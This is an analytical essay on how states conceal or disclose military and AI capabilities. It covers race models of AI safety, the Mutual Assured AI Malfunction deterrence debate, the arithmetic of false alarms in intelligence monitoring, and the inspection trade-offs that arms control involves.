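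A state can sometimes show what a weapon does and hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let Soviet officials learn that its stealth aircraft were real while feeding them misleading technical information. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach to navies, which could convince rivals of their range against ships while withholding the technical data. He adds that secret weapons may disappoint in war because crews cannot practise with them under realistic conditions.

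Secrecy can also distort a state's estimate of its own strength. Green and Long report that in some American war games, even classified ones, players had to trust that certain secret weapons, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust", existed and would work. Few officials can see every secret programme, so a government may bargain with a poor idea of what its own forces can do.

### Feigned weakness and deliberate doubt

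In the autumn of 1950, American officials had to judge whether China would fight if United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. They saw few of the preparations they expected. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) describes how Chinese troops marched secretly over mountain roads, under orders to freeze if an aircraft appeared. In late November, the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. There were over 300,000, and they defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

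China hid the army that might have deterred the Americans, even though it wanted to keep them away from its border. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state wants contradictory things. It wants its rival to think it strong during bargaining, but if they end up fighting, it would prefer that the rival had thought it weak and prepared badly.

In Slantchev's model, A makes a demand and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, war follows, but B can first pay to mobilise more forces. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and mobilising costs B 10. A weak A wins 30% of the time against an unprepared B and 25% against a mobilised one. A strong A wins 70% and 50%. Mobilising therefore gains B 5 points against a weak A and 20 against a strong one. If q is B's estimate of the chance that A is strong, B mobilises when

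5 × (1 − q) + 20 × q > 10,

which means when q is above one third.

A strong A that demands a lot reveals its strength, and its chance of winning falls to 50% if B refuses. If it demands as little as a weak A would, it may get a worse deal, but it keeps a 70% chance of winning a war. Slantchev shows that a strong state will sometimes choose the smaller demand for this reason. A state that doesn't show strength is therefore not necessarily weak. For example, the lack of published figures on Chinese developers' unreleased models is poor evidence that they have no strong ones.

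The Korean case does not prove the theory. Some historians think China's warnings were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, and others think Chinese leaders wanted the war. Feigning weakness also helps a state only when war is fairly likely and surprise would make a large difference in the fighting.

Weak states have reasons to keep rivals unsure of their strength. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large power facing a small one that may have built advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. Some leaders of the large power would never attack, some always would, and opportunists would attack only if they believed the small power was unarmed. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the leader is an opportunist, and that the small power would lose 50 if attacked. If inspectors show that it is unarmed, its expected loss from an opportunist's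 attack is 20, so it has good reason to buy weapons. If nobody inspects, opportunists' doubt may protect it well enough that it does not buy them.

The large power can therefore be safer if it does not inspect the small power, but only if the small power would arm itself when inspections were certain. If weapons are too expensive for the small power, the large power is better off with inspections. Doubt about whether a country is armed also leads some opportunists to attack one that is.

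Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to Iraq, which had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s. Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about this because he thought that doing so would embolden his enemies. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel 2015) shows why a state might choose ambiguity when one rival would attack if it looked weak and another would strike first if it seemed to be growing stronger. Iraq was in roughly that position with Iran and the United States. Its ambiguity did not prevent the American invasion of 2003 and made the case for invading easier to believe.

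Ambiguity would restrain AI development less than it restrains the acquisition of weapons. The small power in the model wants weapons mostly for protection, but governments and companies also want AI for economic growth and would build it even if no rival threatened them.

### Cyber weapons as a precedent

States have competed for decades in cyber capabilities that nobody can count. A cyber weapon is largely knowledge of a flaw in someone else's software and code that exploits it. Green and Long give the example of reported American efforts to stop North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korean engineers learned which weaknesses those methods used, they could fix them. Something similar happened in 2017, when hackers published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier,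 and the tool no longer worked on computers with the fix installed.

No treaty limits how many cyber weapons a state may hold. Inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because states can easily copy the tools. Declarations like those under New START would also make the weapons useless, because rivals would learn what to repair. Governments have instead made promises about use. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts agreed on voluntary norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. That year the United States and China also promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking.

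Even so, open conflict has stayed limited. States constantly spy on one another's networks and occasionally do damage. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges before researchers identified it in 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, and no cyberattack has yet started a war between major powers.

This record shows that great powers can live for a long time with rivals whose software strength they cannot measure, but not that a balance could survive if software became the main source of power. Throughout this period, governments could count one another's missiles, ships and aircraft, and cyber weapons gave nobody a realistic prospect of dominating a nuclear-armed rival. The record is also incomplete, because the most successful operations are the least likely to become public.

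Another difference between AI and cyber weapons is that disclosure weakens AI less. A developer can demonstrate that its model writes excellent software without making the model any worse, so it has less reason to hide the model than a hacking unit has to hide a software flaw. But AI models can now find such flaws, and those discoveries lose their value once the software's owner learns of them. A government could publicize its model's skill at cyberattacks while keeping secret every flaw the model had found. Its rivals would then know how good the model was but not which of their own systems it could break into.

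### What racers do when they know the gap

Besides helping or hurting the state that discloses, disclosure may change how recklessly rivals compete. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

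Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the laggard trails by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to about s − Δ, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard holds back as long as

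(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ / e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity. The table shows this safety level for a leader with a capability of 0.9, when the maximum is 1 and enmity is 0.8.

| What the teams know | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Only their own capability | 0.5 | 50% |
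| Both capabilities, and the rival has 0.3 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Both capabilities, and the rival has 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

If disclosure reveals a wide gap, the leader can be careful, and the risk falls from 50% to 25%. If it reveals a narrow gap, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. Whether disclosure is dangerous on average depends on how often close races occur and how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the average risk in a race between two teams. A higher maximum capability means that ability counts for more than taking risks.

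| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is always safest, but few real teams are in that position. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 came close, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now know far more about their own progress, even if they cannot measure it precisely, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing both capabilities helps in the third row and hurts in the second and fourth.

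Reducing the stakes can make disclosure safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will donate a share of its gains to good causes. In the narrow race above, suppose both teams pledge 90% and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.125, so the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the risk of disaster falls from 87.5% to 20%. Both teams do better than without the pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms are often more willing to make the pledge once they know one another's capabilities, though a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts might break its promise.

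### How much luck matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their two states have net performances k₁ and k₂, meaning capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × (k₁ − k₂))),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. When m is low, cutting safety buys little extra chance of winning, so neither state does much of it.

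Disclosure can make rivals safer or less safe. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close may race to the bottom on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure usually makes rivals safer overall. In an example with high enmity, rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities until m reaches about 6. Above that, they are safer knowing only their own.

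They also consider races in which the loser's precautions affect safety, because both states test or use the dangerous technology. Each state then gains less from its own caution and relies partly on the other's. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55% as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. This version fits AI better, since several companies deploy powerful models at about the same time.

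Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the space race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a narrow gap, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because the countries differed in far more than what they knew about their rivals.

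The atomic bomb is a better example of how decisiveness changes during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. By 1942 British and American officials were confident that a bomb was feasible, and spending rose steeply. They still knew little about Germany's programme, which was much less advanced than they feared. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

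The evidence on the decisiveness of AI development is mixed. The lead among American companies changes often, sometimes within weeks, which suggests that a small lead is worth little. But developers with more computing power tend to build better models, and better models now help with research. If governments come to believe that the first state to automate AI research will win, they will act as if m is high, whether or not they are right.

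*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. States that are nearly equal are again more inclined to race. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the trailing state races to overtake it.

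### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In the models so far, each rival learns how strong the other is. Two models from 2026 concern whether rivals can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and further progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop, provided the other does too. If stops are visible at once, neither firm goes past that point, because each knows the other will follow if it stops.

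If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Racing forever can then be stable even though both firms would prefer to stop together. Faster detection solves this, but when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, not every increase in speed helps. With moderately fast detection, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so an arrangement in which both stop early can collapse. That arrangement becomes stable again when detection is faster still.

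In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the model described earlier, progress stays hidden until deployment, and firms can slow down and speed up again. Whether firms can hold to the pace of safety research depends on the risk and the lag. The table applies the model's formulas to one set of invented values, in which safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 100% a year and cuts its rival's at 50%, and firms discount future profit at 100% a year.

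| Chance of disaster in each year of racing | Longest lag at which both firms can keep to a safe pace |
|---|---|
| Under 22% | None, so they race |
| 26% | About 3.5 months |
| 33% | About 13.5 months |
| 39% or more | Any lag |

The figures in months depend on the invented values, but the pattern is general. Even full transparency does not make firms slow down when the danger is small, and they slow down without it when the danger is very large. Transparency matters between these extremes, where a firm may gain by committing to show its internal progress. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed unreleased models that were roughly two to four months ahead of their released ones, so a lag of about that length is realistic.

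The 2026 results do not contradict the earlier race models. A leader has more reason to hurry after learning that a rival is just behind, and less after learning that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace.

### Accidents and wars

Emery-Xu and colleagues study accidents caused by rushed development and deliberately leave out preventive attack. Better information can reduce the risk of one and increase the risk of the other, so it matters which one a government is worried about.

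| What both rivals learn | Danger of an accident | Danger of war |
|---|---|---|
| They are far apart, and the gap is steady | Usually falls, because the leader can afford precautions | Falls, because both expect the same result |
| They are close | Rises if a small lead is likely to win | Falls if they had disagreed about who was stronger |
| One will soon pull far ahead | Depends on whether the other thinks it can still catch up | Can rise, because the other may attack first |
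| Both are keeping to an agreed limit | Falls | Falls |

The leading AI developers are close in capability, and China is perhaps six to eight months behind. Two rivals who learn that they are nearly equal are less likely to go to war out of overconfidence, but they have more reason to skimp on testing.

Because war between nuclear powers is so destructive, an exact ranking of their AI systems would do little to keep the peace, and it could make a close race more reckless. Rough estimates of strength, combined with good evidence about whether a rival is respecting a limit, seem better. That judgment is weaker if the two sides' estimates differ so much that the difference could decide the outcome of a crisis.

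### What AI companies show and hide

AI companies behave much as Holmes recommends navies should, publishing their models' test scores and keeping most of their training methods secret. Rivals still learn from a demonstration that the approach works. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months, although OpenAI kept its training method secret. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in 2026, outsiders learned how fast the companies were improving but not how to copy them.

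Companies reveal more than armed forces do because customers will not pay for a model they cannot use and investors want evidence of progress.

Green and Long's question of whether a capability is unique may help explain which companies publish model weights. A company whose model trails the leaders may win users by publishing and gives away little that rivals lack, while a leader would give away something nobody else has. This fits the pattern of open Chinese models and closed American ones, though commercial strategy could explain much of it without any concern for national advantage.

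Companies and their governments may disagree about disclosure as AI becomes more important in war. A company profits when the world knows how good its model is, but its government might prefer that a rival not know. Governments could press companies to delay releasing their strongest models, particularly those that excel at finding software flaws. Foreign analysts would then lose the public releases that the best current estimates of AI power rely on, and outsiders would learn of new advances later.

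## Deterrence by sabotage and the risk of misjudgment

A government alarmed by a rival's AI programme could try to wreck it without starting a full-scale war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any state trying to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and so has less reason to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

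Under mutual assured destruction, governments needed only a rough count of missiles to see that an attack would be suicidal. Under MAIM, they have to know what a rival is building and how close it is to finishing, and the evidence for both is much poorer.

### Why rivals might sabotage an AI project

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might then defeat its rivals in any conflict short of nuclear war or even neutralise their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, so Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the situation great powers are already in, with or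 without a treaty.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an AI project is hard to defend. Hypersonic missiles can hit any data centre above ground, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. A spy who found one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, could learn what most AI companies are doing. The paper warns that China could easily see an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence by satellite and would not wait for it to finish.

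Their main example of a trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system, each working at 100 times human speed. If this made research even ten times faster overall, a developer would make a decade of progress in a year.

A state that suspected a recursion would respond in steps. It would start with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It would then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, followed by missile strikes on them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

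Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep sabotage from escalating. Rivals should make the steps of escalation known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. They should agree not to fortify AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

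### Four problems with watching a rival

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises four objections, all concerning whether the United States and China can see enough of each other's work to know when to act. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor measures of progress because better methods may matter as much, and that this is why DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a new model design and respond too late.

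Progress could also be too fast to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. No intelligence service could detect and assess that in time. If the process took months, MAIM would have an advantage over treaties and sanctions, because a state can prepare its sabotage in advance. This preparation shortens the response time in the warning-time condition but does not reduce the delay in detection.

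Another problem is the number of organisations involved. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, with more in Europe. Chinese spies have benefited from lax security at American companies. American spies find Chinese labs harder to penetrate but can study the models those labs publish. The two governments would therefore have different kinds of evidence about each other, which makes a shared estimate less likely.

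Even a large recursion could be hard to find, because its copies would not all have to run in the same place. At 50 chips per copy, the figure used earlier for illustration, 10,000 copies would need 500,000 chips. Few sites hold that many, but a developer could spread the copies among data centres that also serve customers.

Arnold also objects that espionage can itself cause a crisis. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot tell monitoring from theft. Each state would also have reason to spread false information that made its progress look slower, because looking strong invites sabotage under MAIM, whereas most deterrence rewards it.

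### Red lines that nobody can see

Four months before Arnold, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, made a similar criticism in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper argues that a red line, the point beyond which a state promises to respond, works only if the rival has to cross it to do the harm, the state that set it can monitor it, and both understand where it is.

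Fully automated AI research is a poor place to draw the line under all three conditions. It is about the latest point at which anyone could respond, so even a short delay in detection could make the response too late. Companies also approach it gradually as their models do more of the research, so there is no single moment when the change clearly justifies an attack. Nobody treated the heavy use of the unreleased Model 2 inside Anthropic as crossing a line. Drawing the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, would not solve the problem, because even developers struggle to predict or measure what a model can do.

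MIRI also considers the plan for inspections circular. A state is supposed to threaten sabotage to obtain transparency, but without transparency it does not know which projects to threaten. It could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be blackmail on a scale with little precedent. MIRI would rather draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can watch, and accept the loss of some benefits of advanced AI.

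Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst formerly at RAND, compares the problem with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he recounts how British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. A superintelligent system would leave no such residue, and experts might argue for months about whether one existed.

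### How often an alarm would be wrong

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive advance, and that the intelligence service raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the rival is close and 10% of cases where it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50, and the service would raise an alarm in 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct.

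In general, write b for the chance that the danger is real before any alarm, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is right is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The table changes one number at a time. The last column gives the chance that the rival is close even though no alarm has sounded.

| Case | Danger is real (b) | Detection (d) | False alarms (f) | Alarm is right | Danger despite no alarm |
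|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Danger is rarer | 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Danger is more common | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5.3% |
| Weaker detection | 5% | 50% | 10% | 21% | 2.8% |
| Perfect detection | 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% | 0% |
| More false alarms | 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Few false alarms | 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% | 1.1% |

Detecting every dangerous case would barely make alarms more trustworthy, because nearly all the errors come from the many harmless cases. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% helps far more. Better detection mostly makes the absence of an alarm more reassuring.

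The least certain number is b, and governments have no past cases to estimate it from. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI, much as Allied officials overestimated Germany's atomic programme. If b is really 1% but analysts believe it is 20%, they will think an alarm is 67% likely to be right when it is 7% likely.

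False alarms also accumulate. If each quarterly review has a 10% chance of a false alarm, a state watching a harmless rival has a 57% chance of at least one in two years. If two harmless states watch each other, the chance rises to 81%. These figures assume that reviews are independent, but an analyst who misreads a data centre once may keep misreading it, which would produce fewer but more persistent errors.

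A state could wait for a second, independent source before acting. When both sources raised an alarm, they would be right 77% of the time, but the state would miss 36% of real dangers instead of 20%, and waiting would use up some of its warning time. A second report based on the same satellite pictures would add very little.

### Why a state might act anyway

A government does not need to think an alarm is probably right before acting on it. Sabotage may only partly work, so the earlier condition for a preventive attack becomes

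q × s × L > c,

where q is the chance that the danger is real, s is the share of the loss that sabotage would prevent, L is the loss and c is the cost of acting, including any retaliation. The table uses invented values for three kinds of attack. A loss of 60 is the state's whole share of the disputed prize, as before. A loss of 300 represents a government that fears permanent defeat and considers it five times as bad.

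| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Chance needed, loss of 60 | Chance needed, loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 50% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Open cyberattack | 10 | 50% | 33% | 6.7% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 50 | 90% | 93% | 19% |

With a loss of 60, an alarm that is 30% likely to be right justifies only covert sabotage. With a loss of 300, the same alarm justifies missile strikes, even though the government knows the project is probably harmless. This government would hold back only if its monitoring gave no alarm, which would lower the chance of danger to 1.2%. Without monitoring, it would rely on its starting estimate of 5%, which is enough to justify covert sabotage at any time.

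RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash reached a compatible conclusion in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect advanced AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Leaders could hold these beliefs about the technology whatever their rival was doing. The setting also affects the risk. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

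Fear of attack can also reinforce itself. Arnold describes a government that expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack its rival first. The rival can reason the same way. In the formula, the possibility of being attacked adds to the expected harm from waiting, which lowers the chance of danger at which acting seems worthwhile.

Two RAND analysts who criticised MAIM have since proposed ways to reduce the loss from a rival's breakthrough. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the table, a country that reduced its expected loss from 300 to 60 would need five times as much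 certainty before it attacked. Reducing the loss would help even if monitoring did not improve, though it is unclear how a country would become resilient to technology that does not yet exist.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

The theory also requires the threat of sabotage to change the rival's behaviour. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that it would. They argued that a state that gave up its project would suffer "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", so it might as well continue.

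Suppose every alarm leads to sabotage and sabotage always succeeds. Let G be what a state gains from a successful bid for dominance, and K the damage from sabotage beyond the loss of the bid itself. A state that makes a bid gains G if nobody detects it and loses K if somebody does. A state that holds back still loses K whenever a false alarm leads to sabotage. Making a bid pays when

(1 − d) × G > (d − f) × K.

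With the starting values of 80% detection and 10% false alarms, a bid is worthwhile if G is more than 3.5 times K. If false alarms rise to 40%, the threshold falls to twice K, because a state that makes no bid is then more likely to be sabotaged anyway. If detection falls to 50% and false alarms stay at 10%, a bid is worthwhile even when G is slightly less than K. Rehman and colleagues' objection implies that K is close to zero, in which case a bid is always worthwhile.

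Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a rival, deterrence would have to rely on attacking targets outside the AI project, which is more likely to lead to escalation.

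RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to suggest that states might constantly sabotage each other instead of deterring each other. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages and 1 if both do, while a state that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by sabotaging, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. The study finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in a one-off game between the United States and China, and that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. This supports the claim that states would sabotage each other by default, but it undermines the hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter them.

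### The reply from MAIM's defenders

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They mainly argue that Arnold and the RAND analysts blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race for superintelligence. They say poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They reject the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the stakes.

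This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world without sabotage, because that world is not an available option, but it does not address the error problem. Under MAIM, better cyberattacks would make it easier to act, so governments would act on weaker evidence and make more mistakes. But a well-understood sequence of steps would make each mistake less likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the second effect, and nobody has shown which is larger.

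Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing against critics who judged MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that a victim might not know who had attacked it and that retaliation would be unreliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is awkward because the 2025 strikes hit a country that, according to American intelligence, was not building a bomb.

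They also reject Wildeford and Delaney's argument that the US and Chinese programmes are too close for either to win decisively, because a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They answer the objection that a recursion might be over in days or weeks by saying that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would be enough time for a state with sabotage already prepared, if it noticed the recursion near the start.

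Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Courts also enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" conduct. These examples answer the demand for precise red lines but not MIRI's point about monitoring. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas recursive AI self-improvement could begin inside a company without any outward sign.

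Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might continue despite the threat, but argue that it would then have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research and show that its intentions were hostile. The slowdown makes K larger than Rehman and colleagues assumed, so it does answer their argument. But heavy security is doubtful evidence of hostile intentions, because companies also protect their models against thieves. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges them to do so to keep models away from terrorists, and a foreign government could easily misread that security as preparation for a bid for dominance.

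Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that early attacks would warn a rival that it had crossed a line. Covert sabotage may not give that warning because, as they point out, training runs are unpredictable enough to hide it. A developer that blames a software bug for a failed run has received no warning. A single attack is therefore unlikely to give the defenders both secrecy and a clear signal.

Their best argument is that the threat of sabotage gives states a strong reason to admit inspectors, which they would otherwise be slow to do. The error figures support this. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, a harmless state's chance of setting off an alarm within two years would fall from 57% to 8%. Even a harmless state would therefore gain from inspections, as long as inspectors did not learn its secrets. The argument avoids the circularity MIRI raised, because a state does not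 need to know which projects are dangerous to make other states fear for all of theirs. But the incentive comes from the likelihood of mistaken attacks, so the period before inspections begin would be the most dangerous.

### What players believed in war games

Nobody has seen a government respond to a rival's approach to superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots. Players advised the American president through a simulated national security adviser. US intelligence told them that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Later, an American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government help.

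Players had to decide whether to believe both claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Their responses depended heavily on their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even at some risk to stability with China, and wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

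This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's analysis and suggests that better intelligence would not settle every disagreement inside a government. The exercise is weaker evidence about false alarms and missed advances, because its players received a report of a Chinese programme and argued about what it meant, whereas real analysts would first have to find the programme. All the players also advised the American side, so the exercise did not test whether Chinese officials would draw the same conclusions from the same facts.

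MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides, but the essay's author had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development altogether. The games were few, and their rules partly determined how well sabotage worked. They still resemble RAND's model of mutual sabotage more than a standoff in which neither side dares to begin.

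## How AI limits could be checked, and what checking exposes

A harmless state would gain from admitting inspectors if they learned only that it was harmless, but few inspections reveal so little. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame this problem for most failures to limit arms. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state cannot show inspectors its resolve but can show them its factories, and if it showed enough of them, nobody would need to trust it. States usually refuse because the inspectors would see other things too.

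### The range of workable inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B could arm in secret and state A wants to stop it. A can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or war, all of which are costly. The two can instead make a deal in which B stays unarmed and A gives it better terms. The deal works only if A is likely enough to catch cheating that B would not try it (transparency), and if A does not learn so much that it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal (security).

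A simplified version shows how the requirements collide. Let t be the chance that A catches B cheating. If B gains G by cheating undetected and loses L when caught, it complies as long as

t ≥ G / (G + L).

A can catch some cheating with its own satellites and spies, with a chance of u. To get from u to t it needs B's cooperation, and what it learns on the way improves its prospects in a conflict by E × (t − u), where E measures how much inspection exposes. If A prefers the deal to fighting an uninspected B by a margin of M, it keeps the deal as long as

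t ≤ u + M / E.

The table uses invented values. In the starting case G is 30, L is 20, u is 30%, M is 10 and E is 20.

| Case | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 80% | 60% to 80% |
| Cheating pays twice as much (G = 60) | 75% | 80% | 75% to 80% |
| Inspection exposes twice as much (E = 40) | 60% | 55% | None |
| Same exposure, but conflict is costlier (M = 20) | 60% | 80% | 60% to 80% |
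| Better satellites (u = 65%) | 60% | No limit | No inspectors needed |

If inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, E is zero and the upper limit disappears. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible and that monitoring never has to be perfect, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. A would see any cheating at once and respond as slowly as it would have without a deal, so the deal leaves it no worse off. Short warning time is still dangerous, but in this model it is no reason to refuse an agreement.

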